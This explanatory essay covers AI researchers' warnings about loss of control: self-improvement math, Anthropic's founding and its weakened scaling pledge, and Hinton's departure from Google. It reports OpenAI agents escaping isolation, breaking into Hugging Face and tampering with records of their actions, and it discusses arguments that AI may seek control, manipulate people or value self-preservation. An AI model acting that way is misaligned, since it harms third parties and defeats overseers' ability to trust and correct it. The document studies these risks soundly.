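# Warnings from inside: AI capabilities researchers on control and the pace of progress

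## Capabilities research, self-improving AI and the forms dissent takes

Since 2020, some of the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have warned that the technology may escape human control, or that it is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. Most worked at Google, at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or at Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and makes the Claude models. Several resigned, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, voted against its chief executive. Others signed open letters, and in September 2026 a few OpenAI researchers published their fears and kept their jobs.

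Many of these warnings came from capabilities researchers, who work to make AI models able to do more. Warnings about an industry usually come from outsiders or from insiders whose job is to look for hazards.

### Who does what in a frontier lab

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its day. Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of data and picks up general knowledge. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing a program, a grader (often automatic) scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. This stage does much to turn a text predictor into an agent, a system that can carry out long tasks by itself. Infrastructure teams run the chips and the software that keeps thousands of them working on a single training run. When these teams improve efficiency,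 the lab can train a larger model or run more experiments for the same money.

Safety researchers, also called alignment researchers, try to make models do what people intend, or to detect when they do not. Policy staff deal with governments and help write the lab's own rules. The line between safety and capabilities is blurry in practice because training that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product.

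A lab pays its pretraining, reinforcement learning and infrastructure staff to speed up progress, often partly in shares that gain value if they succeed. When one of them asks for a slowdown, they are arguing against the work they were hired to do and against their own financial interest. A safety researcher who gives the same warning may be just as right, but a sceptic can easily reply that safety jobs attract people who already think AI is dangerous.

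The other difference is that capabilities researchers work with models before the public knows they exist. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, a group of 22 authors that includes OpenAI and Anthropic staff, point out that labs first use their research-automating systems internally, so a good deal could happen that outsiders can't see. But this access mostly shows researchers how fast models are improving. Someone who tunes training runs knows how quickly the scores are rising but may know little about whether anyone can oversee the resulting model.

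### Three worries that people run together

A typical warning combines three claims in a sentence or two: AI will soon improve itself, people will lose control of it, and progress is too fast for safeguards to keep up. Loss of control here means people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) combines these claims into one argument. He argues that once AI does all AI research, each improvement in algorithms adds more and better automated researchers. Six months of this might bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Labs also train their agents to get as much reward as they can, which may teach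 the agents to undermine human control to get it. A sudden acceleration would make that problem harder to solve and make failure more damaging. He put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three, and said these figures were his subjective beliefs rather than results from a precise model.

The argument hangs together, but a person can accept one of its parts and reject the rest.

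Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term self-improvement broadly enough to cover cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Someone who expects explosive self-improvement might still think the systems will stay obedient, and worry about whom they obey. Chan and colleagues treat this as a separate danger, in which a company or state able to vastly out-think everyone else makes existing checks on power useless.

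Developers can lose control of AI agents that did not come from a runaway feedback loop of self-improvement. In July 2026, OpenAI set roughly 1,200 such agents to work on security tests, isolated from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated anyway, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

A person can fear the pace of progress while expecting every model to do exactly as its user asks, because the danger may come from the user. Chan and colleagues argue, for example, that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject it into each person.

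Which worry a researcher holds affects which remedy they favour. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress for OpenAI, wants to slow the automation of research in particular. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) cites estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggests cutting that to, for example, 10%. Someone who fears only loss of control might care more about better oversight of each model, however fast the models arrive. Someone who fears the pace might want pacing, which means deliberately setting the speed of frontier development, or might prefer to spend the money on defences. A researcher can also consistently regard uncontrolled superintelligence as the greatest threat to humanity, think it decades away, and meanwhile keep building stronger models.

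### When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same faster. In 1965, I. J. Good, whom Ord quotes, reasoned that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". His reasoning makes the loop plausible, but it does not settle how fast improvement would be, because better systems do more research while each new discovery may be harder to find than the last.

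A small calculation makes the question precise. Let S stand for the quality of a lab's AI software and R for all the research effort that has gone into it so far. Suppose that

S = R^r

where r measures the returns to research. Suppose also that AI now does all the research, at a speed proportional to S, on a fixed stock of hardware.

To double S, the lab must multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the automated researchers work twice as fast as they did one doubling earlier, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last.

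If the first doubling takes six months and r = 1.2, the next two take about 5.3 and 4.8 months, and the tenth takes about 2.1. With r = 0.8, the next two take about 7.1 and 8.5 months, and the tenth takes more than two years. With r = 1, every doubling takes six months, which is ordinary exponential growth.

Early on, people inside a lab would need good measurements to tell which case applies. Three doublings, an eightfold improvement, take about 16 months with r = 1.2 and about 22 months with r = 0.8, and either would feel very fast to them. They could therefore still have reason to worry about pace even if the explosion never comes.

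Estimates of r suggest acceleration but don't establish it. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, but that the 90% interval reaches below 1 in two of them. Chan and colleagues averaged those estimates in a slightly richer version of the calculation, which has a separate term for the returns to adding more researchers at once. In this version, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, so if the first takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half. They caution that the data come from years when labs were adding chips very quickly, so some of the progress attributed to software may have come from hardware, and r would be lower with hardware fixed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*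 (2025) calls the evidence inconclusive and advises preparing for an explosion anyway.

The calculation leaves out a lot, most obviously hardware. Researchers need chips to test ideas as well as to run AI systems. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not set off an explosion. Nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow that way. Some research tasks may also remain hard to automate for a long time, and r must eventually fall below 1 as software nears its physical and computational limits.

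Extra intelligence also does not obviously shorten frontier training runs, which can last three months or more. With r = 1.2, the shrinking intervals between doublings never total more than about 55 months, so on paper S becomes infinite in under five years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would literally happen. One obstacle he identifies is the "generation time", the time needed for one round of self-improvement. If that time has a minimum, growth can still be very fast, but it cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the gain from each round. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reply that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so the minimum may itself keep falling. How far it can fall is an open question.

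### Exit, voice and loyalty

A researcher alarmed by all this still has to decide what to do. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) supplied the standard terms for two responses to an organisation's failings. Exit means leaving, and voice means speaking up to change things from within. Loyalty can make people more likely to stay and speak up.

Exit and voice interfere with each other. Hirschman argues that voice suffers badly when an organisation's most valuable members are the ones who leave. When a senior researcher quits a lab in protest, the lab loses one of the few objectors its managers could not easily ignore. But a public resignation also has something of voice in it. Hirschman saw a similar mix in the hippies of his day, who he thought came closer to voice than earlier Americans who simply moved on, because they dropped out so conspicuously. Kokotajlo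 says he left OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly and partly so that he could speak more freely.

Hirschman's emigrants could also stop caring about the country they had left, but a researcher who thinks AI endangers everyone lacks that option, because changing jobs does not remove the danger.

Between 2020 and 2026, dissenters used five channels. The easiest is internal objection, such as talking to a manager or writing a memo to colleagues. It can reach the people able to act, but it leaves almost no public record, so nobody can say how common it is. A board seat carries formal power, including the power to dismiss a chief executive, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023, but very few researchers ever hold one.

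A collective letter, like the "Right to Warn" letter of 2024 or "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, spreads the risk across its signatories and makes the concern harder to dismiss as one person's eccentricity, but all of them have to accept the text. A personal statement by someone still employed can be blunter and more exact, and its author keeps both access and influence, but readers will wonder what the author held back to keep the job. Resigning removes much of that doubt but ends the access. Resignations also differ greatly. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a rival lab, while Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 warning that AI could kill everyone.

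### Two precedents

William Saunders recalls that when he worked at OpenAI he sometimes imagined himself as a nuclear physicist in the 1940s (Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*). Some of those physicists did object. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 co-signers at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory asked the President not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless it had refused surrender terms published in detail (Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*). General Leslie Groves held the petition back until August, an official then filed it as secret, and President Truman never saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, in *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Few of the signatories could continue working in the weapons industry. The biologists of 1974 fared much better. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential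 Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of gene-splicing experiment, and conceded that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated". Scientists everywhere complied, according to the National Library of Medicine, in *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. A conference at Asilomar in California agreed in 1975 to resume the work under strict rules, official guidelines followed in 1976, and within a few years experience showed that the dangers were minimal. Berg and his co-signers were asking colleagues to stop experiments that they themselves controlled, and a single public agency funded most of the work and could withhold the money. Szilard had to go through a general to reach the president he hoped to persuade. AI researchers run the training themselves, as the biologists ran their experiments, but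 their employers decide whether it goes ahead.

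## The OpenAI researchers who left to found Anthropic (2020–2021)

Around the end of 2020 several of OpenAI's senior staff left together, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. They worried that OpenAI was not handling powerful AI carefully enough, so they set up a second frontier lab to do the same work more safely. They reasoned, as Anthropic's staff still do, that a cautious lab can influence how frontier AI is developed only if it is at the frontier itself.

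### Who left and what they had built

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, joined OpenAI in 2016 and led the project that produced GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. Tom Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Benjamin Mann was an engineer on the project. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research on scaling laws, formulas for how a model improves as it grows. Kaplan was a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who also worked with OpenAI. Other founders came from outside capabilities research. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, oversaw safety and policy, Jack Clark ran policy work, and Chris Olah studied what happens inside neural networks.

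Most of them already knew each other's work well. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had ten co-authors, including Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Dario Amodei, and thanked Clark and Olah for discussions and feedback, so six of Anthropic's founders had some part in it. When they left, OpenAI lost several of the people who best understood how to scale language models. It also lost the kind of objector whose departure Hirschman thought would hurt an organisation most.

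### Differing accounts of the split

Dario Amodei has emphasized different reasons for leaving OpenAI. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reports that he wanted to build a more trusted model. In another interview, reported by the technology site The Decoder, he said that he had no technical quarrel with OpenAI's leaders but had stopped believing they were sincere. He had led GPT-3, yet people above him made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and how to release models. In June 2026 he told Bloomberg that there was little point in arguing with people he did not trust and whose vision he did not share, according to Business Today (2026).

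To Vima reports that the founders left because of safety concerns, but also after struggles over power and credit that still cause resentment. According to The Decoder's summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's account, Amodei tried to keep Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, away from GPT-2 and GPT-3. Amodei also felt he deserved more recognition and resented missing important meetings, including one with Barack Obama. In this account, he had begun to lose trust in parts of the leadership by 2017 or 2018, well before GPT-3.

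Outsiders often attribute the departures to Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019. Amodei rejected that explanation in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, adding that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said his concern was how OpenAI handled commercialisation.

These accounts are compatible. Someone who thinks his managers are insincere will probably also resent their control, and a researcher who can't get into the important meetings has little say over safety. But the personal quarrels make the departure weaker evidence of danger than if safety had been the only issue, because the founders might have left even a well-run lab if they disliked its leaders.

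### Why a smooth curve made some researchers worry about pace

According to NDTV, Amodei was already convinced that scaling up models greatly improves them. The evidence came partly from the scaling-law work, in which Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They then measured each model's test loss, a score for how badly it predicts text it has not seen before.

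The loss followed a simple formula. If N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant, then

L = (N_c / N)^0.076

as long as the model has enough data and trains for long enough. Ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, which is a cut of 16%. Kaplan and colleagues found similar formulas for the amount of training data and for computing power, provided that nothing else holds the model back.

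| What grows | Exponent | Cut in loss from ten times as much | Growth needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Training data | 0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Computing power | 0.050 | 11% | about 1 million times |

These returns look poor and, as Kaplan and colleagues noted, they diminish, but they were worryingly reliable. The team saw no sign of the trend bending at the largest scales they tried. The model's shape hardly mattered either, since changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss. A lab could therefore get a better model without a new idea by spending money on more chips, more data and a bigger model, and it could estimate the improvement beforehand.

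Rivals could make the same calculation, because OpenAI had published the result. GPT-3, which followed within months, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model in the study. Nobody had a comparable formula for calculating how much a lab would need to spend to make a model controllable. Anyone who believed the trend would continue therefore had reason to expect capabilities to keep improving predictably, while progress on safety would depend on new ideas.

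The curve predicts how well a model will guess the next piece of text, but not which abilities will come with that improvement. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". A lab could forecast the loss of a model ten times larger quite accurately and still not know whether the model would be able to write working software or deceive a user. The formula also doesn't give dates, because it links loss to resources, and the timing depends on how fast companies choose to spend.

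Small cuts in loss can also matter more than they appear. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. Kaplan and colleagues guessed very roughly that this minimum might be about 1.7 on their scale. If that is right, a model that improves from 2.0 to 1.9 has cut its total loss by only 5% but its avoidable loss by a third.

The figure of 0.076 is now mainly of historical interest. Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to break down at or before roughly a trillion parameters, give or take about a factor of ten, because the formulas for data and computing power contradict each other there. Later researchers usually add the floor to the equation explicitly, with separate terms for model size and data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. The exponents in such an equation apply only to the loss above the floor, so they are not directly comparable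 with 0.076. The slope also varies between experiments, so the law holds only locally.

Researchers have revised the practical advice too. In 2020 labs were advised to use most of any extra computing power for a larger model. With ten times the computing power, a lab would make the model about five times larger and use only about twice the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces large models such as GPT-3 to this advice. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, concluded that model and data should grow about equally, each becoming roughly three times larger in this example. These corrections changed how labs spent their money, but not the basic finding that more resources produce a better model in a fairly predictable way.

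### The case for a cautious lab at the frontier

If money and chips are enough to make models stronger, other companies will probably build stronger models whatever a few worried researchers do. On that view, worried researchers who leave the field only make it less careful, while those who build strong models themselves gain several advantages.

One reason to build frontier models is to have them available for safety research. Anthropic describes work with them as "an essential ingredient" in finding new ways to reduce the risk of AI. Researchers can't easily study how a very capable model deceives its testers if they only have a weak one. Another reason is influence over competitors. Anthropic hoped for what it calls a "race to the top", in which one lab adopts a safeguard and others follow because they don't want to look worse. And if someone is going to build superhuman AI, then by the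 founders' logic it should be the lab that will take the most care. Fortune (2026) describes this as the theory that no rival will act as responsibly, so the most responsible lab has the best chance of getting it right.

The weak point is the assumption that the race will go at much the same speed with or without the cautious lab. By 2023 Anthropic had raised billions from Google, Salesforce and Amazon, Fortune reported. That money paid for a second group of very capable people to compete with OpenAI. Competition usually makes companies hurry, so a founder who joins the race because it seems inevitable may be helping to make it inevitable.

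Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, went further and accused the company of having "largely initiated" the race to self-improving AI. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, he thinks his former colleagues' efforts are genuine and that they understand the stakes, but sees them as "locked in a race" because each of them believes nobody else would act responsibly.

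This goes too far as a claim about the wider AI race. OpenAI had published the scaling laws and built GPT-3 before Anthropic existed, and Google had the money and researchers to follow. Anthropic has also said that it trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and held it back. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Coxon's narrower claim, about the race to automate AI research, is harder to dismiss, since OpenAI and Anthropic now both put a large part of their computing power into AI research. But Anthropic's later actions bear on that claim more than its founding does.

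The replies from Anthropic's side do not really address who started the race. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, answered that the company was "trying its best" and conceded that it did not yet have a plan to make a superhuman system obey its creators. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry. That could be a good reason to keep going now even if entering the race in 2021 was a mistake.

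### A promise to stop

In September 2023 Anthropic made a public promise that seemed to answer the objection, because a lab that races only while its safeguards keep up is much less dangerous than one that races regardless. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the day, and Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.

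Each level had its own security and release requirements. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever it was able to build a more dangerous model before it could meet that model's requirements.

Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and also every three months. It aimed to set the tests to give early warning, with a sixfold margin before real danger. If a model failed and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training while staff checked whether the result was a false alarm. If it was not, the pause would last until the safeguards were in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

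In a footnote, Anthropic also wrote that dangerous models at other companies would not make it acceptable to build one of its own. The main exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement that welcomed British government proposals, called the pledge perhaps the most notable aspect of a policy the company was adopting unilaterally.

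Over the next two years Anthropic loosened the details. In October 2024 it dropped the fixed sixfold margin and began testing every six months instead of every three, because frequent tests had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. It also widened the exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, traces this change, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its Level 3 safeguards, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that Level 3 security had to stop, arguing that the risks in question did not call for protection against them.

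Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anyone who read only this summary would have thought the promise much stronger than it was.

### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Kaplan, whose scaling laws had helped to show that spending more on training produces more capable models, was by then Anthropic's chief science officer. He defended the change, telling TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", as Futurism reports.

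Anthropic (2026) gave three connected reasons. First, the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A pause based on such evidence would have persuaded few people outside the company. Second, governments had moved slowly, and those in the United States had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. Third, some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a standard for protecting a model against theft by the most capable states, which the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible".

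The older argument about the frontier lay behind these. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This conflicts with the 2023 pledge. If a lab's influence depends on being at the frontier, it loses more of that influence the longer it pauses. The founders' argument was therefore always going to make the pledge hard to keep once keeping it required a sacrifice.

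Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-level research teams. If it has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay to match its competitors if there is strong evidence that all those at that level have strong safety measures. These promises don't cover the case that worries people most, in which several labs are equally advanced and at least one is careless. Anthropic no longer promises to pause in that case, though it still can, and it did pause some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer of 2026.

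### How critics and defenders judge the change

Critics disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word or admitted something that was already true. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats the dispute as a question of trust. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new approach, was not at Anthropic when it made the old commitments. His absence then matters because people had relied on those commitments. A researcher who joined in 2024 because the company had promised to stop if necessary could reasonably feel misled, even if the fine print allowed the change.

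Williams and Freund are more forgiving, although their first reaction was negative. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also think a real pause would have been a believable sign of danger because it required a sacrifice, and that people will be less alarmed by a report in which Anthropic admits high risk and then justifies a release. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it won't keep. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause.

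In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, including some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund welcome both, but note that the company sets the goals, judges its own progress and mostly decides what to leave out.

Anthropic did influence other companies, and this is the part of the founders' argument that the record supports best. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed in all. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks of this kind. Anthropic can't take all the credit, because Paul Christiano and the testing organisation ARC Evals were already developing the idea and the British government was promoting something similar. Still, a small lab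 with weak models would probably have had less effect.

There is much less evidence that a cautious lab will hold back when doing so would put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic removed the pledge before any model had required it to choose between stopping and falling behind. Williams and Freund also fear that companies that copied the original policy will now cite the new one as an excuse to weaken theirs. They add that if the real obstacle is that no company can stop alone, Anthropic should, by its own reasoning, be pushing harder for laws that would bind all of them.

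## Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google (2023)

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, at the age of 75. He wanted to warn people that the technology he had worked on for fifty years might take control from them.

Few people had done more than Hinton to make AI capable. In 1986 he co-wrote a paper on backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust each connection in a neural network so that the network makes fewer mistakes. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, which beat its rivals by a wide margin in a major image-recognition contest. Google bought the three men's company for $44 million, according to the New Statesman, and Hinton worked at Google half time for ten years, rising to vice president and engineering fellow. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

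### What he said about leaving

On 1 May, The New York Times published Hinton's first interview about leaving Google. Fortune (2023) reports that he told the paper he regretted his life's work because people could misuse AI, and that he could not see how to stop "bad actors" from doing so. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. Anthropic's founders justify building frontier models with much the same reasoning.

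Hinton seems to have regretted his work less than the headlines suggested. In an interview from the same week, reposted by the blogger paserbyp (2023), he said he had no real regrets because until very recently he had thought the danger was a long way off. He may have been sorry about where the work had led but still thought it had been reasonable to do.

In PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the "Existential Threat" of AI* (2023), Hinton said that people wanted to believe he had left Google because the company was doing bad things, and that this was "more or less the opposite of the truth". He thought Google had behaved responsibly. But he also thought it dishonest to take a company's money and ignore its interests when talking to journalists, so he preferred to stop taking the money.

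In 2024 Hinton told interviewers at the University of Edinburgh that he had left Google "because I was old" and had used the opportunity to warn people. His departure was therefore partly an ordinary retirement, which makes it weaker evidence of a crisis inside Google than a protest resignation would have been.

Hinton did not reveal any secrets after leaving Google. When PBS asked what he could say now that he couldn't have said a few months earlier, he answered, "Not much, really." In March, while still at Google, he had told CBS it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity, Futurism reported.

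Hinton risked little by speaking out. He was famous, had money from the sale of his company and had no career left to protect. A researcher of thirty with unvested shares would have risked far more by giving the same interviews, so we can't infer from his example how many younger colleagues agreed with him or how Google would have treated them. But one of the people who understood neural networks best had changed his mind, and there is good reason to think he was sincere. In February, before any publicity, he had emailed Roger Grosse, a colleague at the University of Toronto, to say that AI had a good chance of ending humanity within 20 years. His sincerity doesn't make him right, so we still have to examine his argument.

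### Why copies of a network can outlearn a brain

Hinton gave PBS three reasons for changing his mind. First, PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why jokes were funny, which he had long used as a test of understanding. Second, chatbots held thousands of times more general knowledge than any person, although he estimated they had about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the brain. The third, which finally convinced him, was that digital networks can share what they learn.

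A network stores its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. A lab can put identical copies of a network on many machines and show each copy different data. Each copy works out how it would change every weight to fit the data it has seen. The copies then exchange these proposed changes, and all of them apply the average. With K copies, a weight w becomes

w + (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δw_K) / K

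where Δw₁ is the change proposed by the first copy, and so on. Suppose a weight stands at 2.4, and one of two copies would raise it by 0.1 and the other by 0.3. Both set it to 2.6. Each copy has now learned something from data that only the other saw, and because the two are still identical, they can do it again.

People can't share knowledge by copying connection strengths, because no two brains are wired alike. Hinton said in a podcast transcribed by The Singju Post (2025) that knowing the strength of every connection in someone else's brain would not help him, since his own neurons work slightly differently. People have to put what they know into sentences, and the listener's brain has to work out how to change its own connections.

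In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their changes. His estimates for human conversation range from ten to a few hundred bits a second. At 100 bits a second, a person would have to talk without a break for more than 300 years to convey that much.

That comparison probably exaggerates the practical advantage. Many of the trillion bits record tiny adjustments that hardly matter, while one good sentence can save a listener years of work. The copies also pool their learning during training, not after every conversation. The ChatGPT of 2023 did not update its weights each time it talked to someone, so a fact one user taught it did not immediately reach the other copies. Even so, the method lets a single model learn from far more text than anyone could read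 in a lifetime.

### How his estimate changed

For most of his career Hinton had assumed that computers would learn better as they became more like brains. On that view the brain was well ahead, and machines would catch up only as researchers understood it better. If digital networks already had a better way of learning, labs might not need to wait for that understanding. They could keep making the networks bigger, which the scaling laws suggested would keep working.

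In 2015 Hinton had suggested that AI would not match the brain until at least 2070, the New Statesman reports. Just before he changed his mind, he thought it might take up to 50 years, and afterward he thought it would take between 5 and 20, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

His argument supports the direction of this change much better than it supports the numbers. Efficient sharing helps explain why a chatbot knows so much, but it doesn't show when a machine will plan or invent better than people do. Hinton acknowledged this to PBS, comparing prediction to looking into fog, with a wall at about five years.

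Hinton used a second argument to explain why a machine might try to take over, since faster learning alone gives it no reason to. He made this argument at a conference that same week, as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. People will want AI systems that can set their own subgoals, because such systems are more useful. More control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system is likely to adopt gaining control as a subgoal. It would also have learned from books how people manipulate one another, and could get people to do what it could not do directly.

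### LeCun and other critics

LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time and a former postdoctoral researcher under Hinton, rejected both arguments. He wrote in April 2023 that AI was still "missing something big", because babies and animals understand how the world works and AI systems do not. He called a takeover very improbable and fairly easy to prevent. He also pointed out that Hinton had been thinking about the subject for only a couple of months and, according to the New Statesman, that Hinton's predictions about jobs had been wrong before.

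Hinton told the magazine that their dispute came down to whether ChatGPT understands what it says, and he thought it did. He rejected the idea that a system has to act on the world to understand it, which he said was "awfully tough on astrophysicists", who cannot act on black holes. This is a fair answer to LeCun's claim about understanding, but it leaves open how much a system trained only on text would miss. Whether ChatGPT understands may also be the wrong question to settle first. Grosse thought the important question was whether AI systems could influence and control people, and a system might do that without understanding the world as a child does.

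Hinton and LeCun disagreed more seriously about whether AI would obey people. LeCun thought designers could give an AI an objective that would keep it from acting badly. Bengio, who by then shared Hinton's fears, replied that it is very hard to write an objective that captures exactly what its author wants, because the system usually finds loopholes. Hinton doubted that a very intelligent system would keep doing only what less intelligent people wanted. In 2024 he told the Edinburgh interviewers that even a useful robot would need some sense of self-preservation, if only to avoid damaging itself, and that this was the start of a "slippery path" to desires of its own.

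Other critics doubted that AI wanted anything. David Barber, who directed an AI centre at University College London, had heard the arguments about runaway intelligence but noted that nobody was giving these systems the agency they would need to carry out such threats. When the New Statesman's interviewer suggested that Hinton was attributing motives to machines, Hinton agreed that nobody knew what motives, if any, existing systems had. He said he was not confident in his conclusions, only that there was "not nothing to worry about".

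Barber's objection has held up worst, because companies have since built agents that act on their own for long periods. The Hugging Face break-in, which nobody had ordered, is evidence against LeCun's view that it would be easy to prevent AI from seeking power over people, though it doesn't prove that AI will do so.

### Two public statements

Hinton's interviews came between two collective appeals. In March 2023 an open letter asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. By early May more than 27,000 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and Bengio, but not Hinton. He told PBS the request was "completely unrealistic" because AI would be too useful in medicine, materials and weather forecasting for anyone to stop it, although the letter might be a sensible way to get attention. He wanted more money for safety instead.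 He roughly estimated that 99% of spending went to developing AI and 1% to its dangers, and he thought the split should be closer to half and half.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a statement that Hinton did sign. Its signatories declared in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton's name headed the list. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, as did Sutskever and many other lab staff. None of those three chief executives had signed the March letter.

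The second statement was much easier for the heads of the leading AI labs to sign because it did not ask them to do anything. They could agree that AI might kill everyone and still train larger models. Hinton told the Edinburgh interviewers that he had concentrated on the threat to human existence because many people were dismissing it as science fiction. The second statement made the threat harder to dismiss, which the longer letter could not do, because both the lab heads and a researcher as prominent as Hinton had signed it.

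How much of this was due to Hinton is uncertain, because ChatGPT had already alarmed many people and Bengio had spoken out before him. But his standing clearly got him a hearing. Within weeks of leaving Google, he spoke to Senator Bernie Sanders about fake videos and met the head of the British prime minister's policy unit in Downing Street.

### From more research to slowing down

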